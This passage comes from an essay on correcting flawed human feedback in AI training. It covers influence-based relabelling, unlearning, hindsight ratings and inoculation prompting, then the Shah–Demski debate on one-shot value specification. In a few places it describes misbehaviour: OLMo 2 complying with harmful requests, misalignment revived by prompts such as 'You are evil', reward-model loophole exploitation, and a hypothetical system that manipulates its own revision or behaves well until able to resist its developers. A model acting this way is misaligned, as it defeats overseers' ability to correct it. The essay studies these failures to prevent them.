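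Min and colleagues also flipped the highest-scoring labels and retrained. In the sycophancy test, they flipped one and a half times as many labels as they had corrupted. Accuracy on comparisons where the less sycophantic answer was better rose from 55.6% to 71.9%, above the 62.6% they got from uncorrupted data. Where the more sycophantic answer was better, accuracy fell from 74% to 68%. The trusted set contained only comparisons of the first kind, so the correction went too far in that direction. The gain is probably inflated, because they measured it on the same 171 comparisons they had used to choose the labels.

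The method therefore depends on the trusted set, which again serves as a small gold standard. A trusted set of as few as 50 comparisons was enough to find the biased labels, but when Min and colleagues took the set from a different dataset, the method's success at spotting length bias fell from 80% to 62%.

Min and colleagues also simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob. Both judge answers by correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but weigh these differently. Alice labels 432 comparisons and Bob labels 8,218. Influence scores show which of Bob's labels hurt the model's predictions of Alice's choices, and a simple classifier uses the pattern to suggest new weights for Bob. His agreement with Alice, which began at about 73%, increased by 15.8%. A developer could use the new weights to reread everything Bob had labelled, which goes further than finding bad labels. But the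 simulated Bob rates an answer's correctness exactly as Alice does, and real non-experts often can't.

#### A harmful behaviour in a released model

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, an open model from AllenAI, normally refused harmful requests. But if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", it complied 7% to 8% of the time. The last training stage used comparisons, and the version from before that stage almost never complied.

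For each comparison, their method measures how that earlier version's internal activity differs between the accepted answer and the rejected one. This difference gives the direction in which the comparison pushes the model. The researchers calculated a similar direction for the bad behaviour, then ranked all 378,341 comparisons by how closely they matched it. Many high-ranking comparisons had the same fault: the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

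Removing the top 30,000 comparisons, about 8% of the data, and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. Switching the labels on those comparisons instead cut harmful responses by 78%. Yeh and Li had found that removal worked better, but in the suspect comparisons they looked at, both answers were often bad. In OLMo 2's data, one answer was clearly right and the label marked the other as better, so switching the label taught the model to refuse.

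Ranking the comparisons cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having a language model judge them all. Retraining cost extra, and because each test required it, Xiao and Aranguri studied one behaviour thoroughly instead of several. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, from 2025, found influence functions promising for filtering comparisons, but they required so much computing that the researchers could use only one small dataset.

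*Concept Influence* (2026) provides further evidence that a minority of examples can cause most of the harm. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced a harmful trait, and training on only the worst 10–20% sometimes produced a more "evil" model than training on the full dataset.

#### When the cause is harder to find

A bad label is harder to trace through the last step of RLHF, in which the model learns from its own scored outputs. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour at this stage by rewarding a small model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, retraining without the rewarded outputs reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random outputs changed nothing, so the rewarded outputs had clearly helped to cause the behaviour.

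The methods meant to find them did little better than a crude control that ranked training steps by the size of the weight change and ignored the behaviour. The control matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. One method seemed to pick out the right outputs in one run, scoring 0.62 where chance is 0.50, but dropped to 0.53 when Nautiyal sampled new outputs from the same model. This is one researcher's work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but a method that fails on a cause this simple is unlikely to do well on a subtle one.

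Some behaviours may not have a small set of causes. Nautiyal cites Blank and colleagues, who found that sycophancy was spread across a whole comparison dataset, so filtering it out meant losing much of the data. If most raters slightly prefer agreement, no single label causes the sycophancy. Attribution helps developers replace particular labels but, except in the experiment with Alice and Bob, it doesn't help them interpret the others.

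### Remove a judgement without retraining

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) applies it to tasks such as making a model less harmful and less likely to hallucinate, and compares the results with methods that include full retraining.

A common technique, negative preference optimization, treats the unwanted answer as the loser of a comparison with no winner and trains the model to make that answer less likely. *CALIBURN* (2026) explains that developers often combine this with training on data they want the model to retain, because the model may otherwise lose general knowledge too. Another technique adds a winner to the comparison, a reply in which the model declines to answer.

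These methods may hide what a model learned instead of removing it. According to *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), training a model to decline to answer changes which reply it is most likely to give but does not directly remove the stored fact. The refusals can also help an attacker work out which prompts the developers wanted it to forget.

Forgetting an answer also differs from withdrawing a judgement. If a user's approval raised the archiving plan's probability from 20% to 69% and she then withdraws it, the estimate should return to 20%. Training against the plan treats her withdrawal as disapproval, which would lower the estimate to about 3%, and flipping the label has the same effect. If she approved the plan by accident and has no opinion about it, both methods replace a mistaken approval with a mistaken disapproval.

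A developer could make a more careful correction with the influence formula, which estimates how the weights would shift if one label counted slightly less. Scaling up that shift gives an estimate of the weights with the label removed entirely. But the formula describes tiny changes and assumes a simpler loss than a neural network has, so it is less reliable when someone withdraws thousands of labels at once.

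Even perfect unlearning would only let a developer remove feedback. If a reviewer turns out to have used "weird" to mean "unusual", the developer doesn't want to remove her comment, because it is still good evidence that the draft was unusual.

### Ask again once people know the outcome

Sometimes the rater made no mistake given the information she had, and the best remedy is to ask her again later. The shoppers in the earlier example rated a chatbot a second time after learning what they had bought. Liang and colleagues needed thousands of such judgements for training and couldn't let thousands of people make bad purchases, so they simulated the outcomes.

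Their method works like this:

1. A language model plays a customer who wants a certain feature and can't see the product details. It talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy one of three products.
2. The same model then simulates what the customer finds out afterwards, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
3. Knowing this, the simulated customer compares two conversations and picks the better one.
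4. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices, using 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

They measured the customer's real benefit on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

In one simulated test, a chatbot trained on immediate judgements earned a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average benefit was −0.71. Training on judgements made in hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the average benefit to 0.18. In a study with real shoppers and a different model, hindsight judgements also raised the average benefit, from −0.16 to 0.43, and reduced the regret rate from 0.64 to 0.23.

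The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that predicted outcomes with the small chatbot's own model, the average benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that errors in a simulated outcome don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. An immediate rating, by contrast, rewards it for raising the customer's hopes.

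How long to wait depends on how slowly the consequences appear. Liang and colleagues show that if a person sees the first N steps after a conversation, the benefit she misses can distort a comparison by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight and 0.05 with 50. A shopper learns within days whether her television has 8K resolution, but someone who took career advice may not know for years whether it was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations will need other forms of simulation.

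This method replaces early judgements with better-informed ones. It doesn't teach a learner how to interpret the early ones, although pairs of ratings from the same person could help with that. A simple correction wouldn't work because the shoppers revised their ratings differently for each chatbot. On average, they lowered their ratings by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate judgements and raised them by 0.02 for the other. Subtracting a point from every early rating would therefore underrate the honest chatbot. A learner would have to model what each chatbot had led its customers to believe.

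### Generate the labels from a written text

Developers can also store the reasons behind the labels. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers published in 2022, a language model judges answers using a written list of principles. According to Liang and colleagues, the model also refines the answers, and developers use the resulting data to train a reward model. If the developers later revise a principle, they can have the model produce new labels and train again.

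AllenAI created the comparisons for OLMo 2 in a related way, collecting answers from a pool of 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them according to a rubric. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the accepted one, and a random choice from the others became the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri report a cost of $500 for having a language model judge all 378,000 comparisons, which suggests that relabelling a dataset of this size is cheap and that most of the cost lies in retraining.

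Written principles can be reread in a way that individual labels in a trained network can't, so they suit feedback whose meaning changes for the person who gave it. The manager who asked for "professional" messages and later realised she meant respectful ones could add a sentence to her instructions, and the system could relabel a year of messages overnight, without her having to find the ones she had once approved. A better judge could also reread the same instructions and produce better labels without anyone editing them.

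However, the judging model now interprets the text, and it can make the same mistake thousands of times. This process produced the comparisons that taught OLMo 2 to comply with harmful requests, though nobody had included them deliberately. Reading the rubric might not have revealed the problem, because the result depended on how GPT-4o applied the rubric to a harmful request with a word limit.

Relabelling with a single AI judge can make a model worse, as Yeh and Li found in their benchmark. They had GPT-4o score both answers in each comparison and flipped the label wherever the scores disagreed with it. The resulting models scored lower than those trained on the original labels on all four datasets, and on HelpSteer2 the score fell from 6.51 to 5.30. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it rated those from the model trained on relabelled data at least as good more than half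 the time on every dataset. A developer who used the same judge to relabel the data and check the result might therefore conclude that the revision had worked.

That experiment used a general prompt, and a detailed set of principles might do better. But a judge applying a principle such as "be honest" still gives every comparison a confident label unless it can also report its uncertainty. Developers also still need people's individual judgements to check the judge against.

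### Change the instructions shown during training

Suppose a developer knows that her raters favour flattery but can't find the affected labels. She could leave the labels alone, instruct the model to flatter the user during training, and remove the instruction before people use the model. With this technique, called inoculation prompting, the model can earn high scores for flattery by following the instruction, so it is less likely to learn to flatter users in general.

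This could work partly because a label the model already predicts barely changes its weights. If the instruction makes the model flattering before training starts, rewarding flattery teaches it little, and training can mainly reinforce whatever else the raters liked.

Two papers with the same title tested the idea in October 2025. One of them, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a small experiment in which the training signal favoured playful, brief answers, but the researchers wanted only the playfulness. They split 3,372 instructions equally between training and testing. With ordinary prompts, the model became both playful and brief. When the researchers asked for brief answers during training, the model became almost as playful but hardly any briefer.

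The researchers could roughly predict the result from how strongly the instruction affected the model before training. An instruction can therefore be too strong. If it makes answers briefer than the training signal favours, training pushes the model towards longer answers, and the model may end up wordier than it was at the start. They saw this happen in one case.

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), used models trained on insecure code. Such training can make a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects. When an instruction during training described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, the trained model didn't show this wider misbehaviour under normal prompts. But the researchers could easily bring it back by telling the model "You are evil". Even the instruction "You write insecure code" brought some of it back, although a user could have innocent reasons for writing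 that.

So the unwanted behaviour is still in the network, and the instruction has changed the conditions under which it appears. Inoculation rereads feedback in a limited sense, since the same label is now read as "good, given what we asked for". But the developer has to choose that reading before training and must already know which trait to ask for. If she discovers the flattery a year later, she has to go back to an earlier version of the model and train it again. Even after retraining, a user who asks for a little encouragement may still get flattery.

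## Feedback given all at once and feedback given over time

Developers can retrain a system, relabel its data or ask people again only if someone can still change the system. One-shot value specification gives this up, because it allows no later correction. The unreliability of feedback looks like a strong reason not to do that. The argument has four premises:

1. Any item of feedback may be wrong.
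2. Some errors show only in what the system later does.
3. A specification closed to revision keeps whatever errors it contains.
4. The harder a system optimises, the more damage those errors do.

The conclusion is that developers shouldn't fix an AI system's values once and for all.

### Do the premises hold?

In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that we can't treat any evidence about what a system should do as absolute. But a specification built from many pieces of fallible evidence can still be correct. If raters make mistakes independently, a reward model can rank all the answers correctly even though any one label may be wrong. Showing that the whole specification may be wrong also requires errors that recur in the same direction, such as a preference for confident answers. Demski does expect people to have such systematic biases, and he thinks only reinterpretable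 feedback can untangle them.

A specification also has to get a lot right at once. If it settles 200 questions and has a 99% chance of being right about each, it has only a 13% chance of being right about all of them. This calculation assumes the questions are independent, which they wouldn't really be, and many of the mistakes would probably be trivial.

Many errors go unnoticed until a system acts on them. OpenAI learned how badly GPT-4o flattered people only after millions could use it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, gives an older example. It reproduces an experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for each of three Atari games and used it to train a new player from scratch. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real game score plummeted. Because people were no longer giving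 feedback, they could not close the loopholes the player had found.

However, behaviour can reveal an error too late. Leike and colleagues point out that feedback on what a system has done is only reactive, and that a personal assistant should never write some emails, even once. People have to warn the system about those in advance. So although this premise is a good reason to keep a system correctable, it gives people little reason to delay feedback until something goes wrong.

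The third premise is true almost by definition, but people can make a revisable specification worse as well as better. Armstrong and colleagues also showed that a system that would gain from a particular revision may try to bring it about. Locking the specification would be better if the developer had got everything right, but she has no gold standard to check it against.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked the quality of models' answers as optimisation took the models further from where they had started. The training signal was imperfect throughout, but quality rose at first and fell only after a lot of training. A slightly wrong specification may therefore work well for a weak system but badly for a strong one.

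The argument is strongest against permanent specifications for capable systems with broad tasks. Nobody needs to revise a chess program's goal, because the rules of chess determine who has won.

### When feedback arrives and how the learner reads it

"One-shot" can mean that people give all their feedback at once, or that a learner decides what the feedback means and never reconsiders. Either can be true without the other. For an example, we can return to the rater who calls nearly everything bad before lunch, and an answer that starts with a 50% chance of being good.

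| | The learner always treats her labels as 90% reliable | The learner can revise how it reads her labels |
|---|---|---|
| **People give all the feedback before training** | She marks the answer "bad" one morning. Its chance of being good falls to 10% and stays there. | The same batch shows that she marked three good answers "bad" that morning. The chance returns to about 50%. |
| **People keep giving feedback** | She marks the answer "bad" on ten mornings. The chance falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion. | The learner discounts her morning labels and asks again after lunch. If she now says "good", the chance rises to 90%. |

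When the learner's reading of the feedback was fixed, more feedback made it more confident in a wrong conclusion. It was still unsure after one label but practically certain after ten.

All four combinations exist, at least in theory. Ordinary offline RLHF fits the Boltzmann model to a stored set of comparisons and does nothing further. Min and colleagues also used a stored batch in their experiment with Bob, a simulated non-expert, but they changed how much each of his criteria counted. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah discussed his work on learning people's biases at the same time as their goals, an aim that doesn't require feedback to keep arriving.

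In a recent Google DeepMind experiment, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) combined continual feedback with a fixed reading. They collected new choices throughout training but read them all with the same Bradley–Terry formula. Demski's proposal to restart training with all the feedback in place combines continual feedback with a revisable reading, though nobody seems to have built it. Commercial developers come closest when they collect new comparisons and rethink the old ones before retraining, but the developers do the rereading rather than the AI system.

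So the claim that no feedback is perfect is a direct objection to fixed readings but only an indirect objection to one-shot collection, because a stored batch may lack what the learner needs to correct its reading. The batch in the table happened to include three answers whose quality the learner knew from another source. If it hadn't, the learner would have had no way to get them. A batch also can't contain judgements of behaviour that doesn't exist yet.

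In 2019, Shah gave a more general reason for wanting feedback along the way. He compared learning a complete set of human values in advance to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer could in principle do it by predicting the weather, the other cars and the friction of every stretch of road, but in practice small errors would build up. A car whose heading is off by 1 degree will be more than 10 kilometres off course after 600 kilometres. If it can check its position and steer back every 100 metres, it will always stay within 2 metres of its course.

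In Shah's comparison, the sensors stand for information about what people want, and the wind stands for new technologies and situations. He thinks any plan for making AI do what people want needs some way to learn what they want in radically different circumstances, though he doesn't insist that the system consult them every few minutes.

Frequent feedback isn't enough if the feedback is wrong. If the car steers by a compass that is off by 1 degree, it will still end up 10 kilometres off target, even if the compass is checked every 100 metres. Correcting the course requires finding the compass error, perhaps by comparing its readings with landmarks. Shah noted that the analogy is imperfect because a driver knows where Los Angeles is, while people don't fully know what they want. Someone therefore also has to look after the process by which people find out what they want.

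### Shah's objection and Demski's reply

Shah returned to timing when he reviewed Demski's recursive quantilizers. The idealised algorithm takes in all its human feedback at the beginning, and Shah thought it would be too hard for people to give good feedback all at once. He said the approach might be acceptable if most of the feedback concerned the system's reasoning instead of its answers, but he still found it fairly worrying.

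In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski replied that he had always meant the procedure to be interactive but hadn't emphasised it. He also thought, in effect, that Shah had the exception backwards. He said people can't give very good feedback on reasoning unless at some point they look at examples of the system reasoning. They can add invented examples of catastrophically bad behaviour, but according to the post, most of the labels on how to judge systems may come from watching early versions at work.

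Demski pictures training as movement in two directions. People can add feedback, or they can let the system run through more generations, in which its own rules increasingly decide what counts as good. With very little feedback, more generations produce nonsense. With a moderate amount, they may produce a capable system with the wrong aims. With enough, he expects them to lead to a good system whatever happens along the way. In the ideal, people add all the feedback first and then run the generations. Real training would alternate between the two, so the ideal defines only the result to aim for. The weak point, which he admits, is that it's hard to know how many generations a given amount of feedback can support.

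Shah also worried that the earliest feedback would decide how the system interprets the rest. Demski's answer was to restart training with all the feedback in one pool. Each restart takes more computation as the pool grows. Asghari and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that works this way. After every 400 batches of 64 choices, they went back to the initial models and trained on everything collected so far. They report that shorter intervals improve the results but that the number of models to train makes the approach "computationally onerous". At their interval, training on 200,000 choices means processing about 917,000, because each restart repeats the earlier ones. Restarting after each batch would mean processing 313 million.

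Most of those readings would come late in training, though. Restarting after each of the first ten batches would take only 3,520 readings, while restarting after each of the last ten would take about 2 million. Demski most wants restarts at the start of training, when the system is least able to interpret new data and restarting takes few readings.

Restarts don't remove all dependence on the starting point. The version that Asghari and colleagues tested reads the whole pool with the same formula each time, so the order of the choices stops mattering but a mistake in the formula remains. Demski's design also has to begin with a literal reading. Leike and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, because an algorithm can't learn how to interpret feedback unless it can already interpret some. They suggest starting with familiar kinds of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations,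 and using those to teach the system new kinds.

Demski also considered teaching the system to aim for the result it would have reached if it had started with everything it knows now. That might avoid many restarts. But he noted that the system would have to learn this early, so a mistake in teaching it would raise Shah's worry again.

### Is "probably fine" good enough?

Shah would settle for methods whose failures developers can notice and repair as systems improve. One of his examples is a whitelist of situations in which the system may use its own judgement. In any other situation it falls back on a safe routine, and developers extend the list over time. If they extend it too slowly, the system can't do its job, which is much better than the system being dangerous.

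The safe failure depends on recognising which situations are on the list. Shah would train a classifier to recognise them, but it too would learn from fallible feedback. He also acknowledges that his approach works only if developers can make the repair. The approach would fail if a system behaved well until it was strong enough to resist them.

In his review, Shah wrote that if a system learns an adequate notion of being helpful or open to correction, "we're probably fine". Demski replied, partly as a joke, that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tend to take that phrase as a strong sign that they are not fine. More seriously, he argued that anyone tempted to say "probably fine" should give an actual probability or describe the further research that would justify confidence. He thinks that people who don't hold themselves to this standard tend to settle for whatever they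 can get away with. If the case for a system's safety rests on ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only about 60%.

Shah agreed that the phrase isn't enough to support an argument and called it an offhand remark in a newsletter with little space. The two still disagreed about how well developers will know their own systems. Shah imagined a system with, say, five times human intelligence. Its developers could inspect its reasoning, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to understand it. He thought any harmful tendency the developers missed would probably have little effect, because otherwise they would have caught it.

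Demski asked how they would know that the figure was five. A system can be more capable than its performance suggests. His example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which imitated any one person only moderately well but could imitate a far greater variety of people than any human could. Developers who misjudged a system in this way might rely on tests that were no longer adequate for it. Shah then restated his claim without the number, saying that developers can find techniques that keep working when computing power, data and model size grow by several orders of magnitude. Demski thought this was hard to argue for at scales nobody can yet experiment with, but conceded that it is also hard to make a strong argument that covers every scale.

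Demski's argument about how assumptions add up seems right, but it also applies to his own proposal, which needs a safe starting distribution, an adequate literal reading and people who notice trouble in time. Shah's method has the advantage that some of its assumptions get tested along the way. Neither man defends one-shot value specification, and both Shah's repairs and Demski's restarts require a system that developers can still change. Demski even suggested that his scheme could be a useful tool at some stage if alignment does progress by successive repairs.

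### A specification that provides for its own revision

Someone who wants to set an AI system's values once can reply that a good specification would allow for people learning more. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. Roughly, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, as far as their wishes would then agree. On this view, a closed specification needn't preserve people's errors, because a system following it could conclude that most of the labels people gave it were mistaken.

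But people would have to write the procedure, and they could get it wrong. They would have to decide what counts as knowing more, how long the thinking should go on and whose wishes to include. The manager who asked for "professional" messages realised that she had meant respectful ones only after working with her colleagues for a year. A procedure that gave a simulated manager every relevant fact on her first day might never reach the same view. Shah similarly argued that the idealised people some proposals rely on won't give good feedback unless they go through experiences like those real people have.

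If the procedure has a flaw like this, nobody can fix it. The manager can object to what the system does, but her objection counts only as evidence about what a better-informed version of her would want, and a system that has high confidence in its extrapolation may override it. Armstrong and colleagues' method for protecting a goal from tampering had the same drawback.

The defender could answer the objection by adding a clause that lets people amend the procedure itself. But the specification would then no longer be one-shot, because people could change anything in it, including the clause.

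The defender's best remaining point is that every design fixes something in advance. Shah himself says that developers always have to specify something, if only the code, and may specify it wrongly. Demski's design also starts from a scoring rule and a trusted distribution that people wrote, but people who see a bad result can rewrite both and start again. So the argument from imperfect feedback can't rule out fixed starting points, but it gives a reason to make sure that the people who might discover they are wrong can change them.

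### What "online" training has tested

Many experiments have compared online with offline training from preferences, but most can't settle whether feedback over time is better, because "online" has two meanings. It can mean that new judgements are collected during training or, as in the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), that the training data come from the current version of the model, even if no person judges them. New judgements can correct old ones, but a fixed reward model can only apply the old judgements, including any mistakes, to new answers.

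Tang and colleagues compared training on new answers with training on old ones. A large preference model stood in for people and relabelled four public datasets. In offline training, a small language model learned directly from those labels. In online training, a separate preference model of the same small size learned from the same labels, then judged new answers as the language model produced them. Although the large model gave no further judgements until the evaluation, online training generally produced better answers at the same distance from the starting model, and its best results were higher on all four datasets.

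This improvement can't have come from new information about what people wanted, because there was none, so Tang and colleagues looked for other causes. They saved the answers and judgements from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training, which closed little of the gap except perhaps on the Chatbot Arena data. Training on answers similar to those the starting model would write helped, but using answers from the strongest online models barely did. The benefit seems to come from training the model on its own current answers, so the finding is about how efficiently training uses judgements, not whether those judgements are right.

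One of their measurements does suggest why fresh judgements might matter. As the language model moved away from the original data, the preference model had to judge more unfamiliar answers, and it agreed less and less often with the large model that stood in for people.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also finds that training in rounds beats offline training. Here too, a preference model fitted to the offline comparisons judges the new answers. The paper proposes an offline method that captures the advantages of the iterative one, so those advantages are unlikely to come from asking people new questions.

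*CroCo* (2026) found the opposite. On Danish tasks, offline training improved a model by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, and the model kept the gain. Online training, in which the same public reward model scored 16 new answers to each prompt, left the model within 0.2 points of its starting score. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly pushing the model toward whatever the reward model overrates, while offline training uses the reward model only once, to label the data. That fits the premise that optimisation enlarges errors, but this is one comparison with one model in one language, and the paper doesn't test the explanation separately.

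So online training with a fixed judge helps only sometimes, and none of these three papers directly addresses whether people should keep giving feedback.

The experiment by Asghari and colleagues comes closer, because new judgements arrived throughout. They trained a language model with 9 billion parameters and updated it after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers, and a set of 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair the rater would choose. The algorithm then selected the pair on which the networks disagreed most for the rater to judge. When the task was to say whether a comment was positive or negative, for example, it would select "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", since it would learn nothing from a choice between two answers that mean the same thing.

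With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a 1,000-fold advantage at a million choices, but that extends a fitted curve well beyond their data. Part of the gain came from technical changes, including one that prevented the mid-training collapse in performance seen with earlier online methods.

The result is good evidence that well-chosen questions can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. It is weaker evidence about mistaken labels, because no people took part. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made the choices, with random variation that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. The learner therefore interpreted those choices with the correct formula, which no one can count on with people. The same simulated rater also judged the final models, so learning any bias it had would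 have counted as success. Its preferences also never changed in response to what the model had learned to do.

Although the simulated shoppers judged with hindsight, Liang and colleagues needed only one batch of their comparisons to train the better chatbot. They didn't test whether asking the shoppers repeatedly would have helped.
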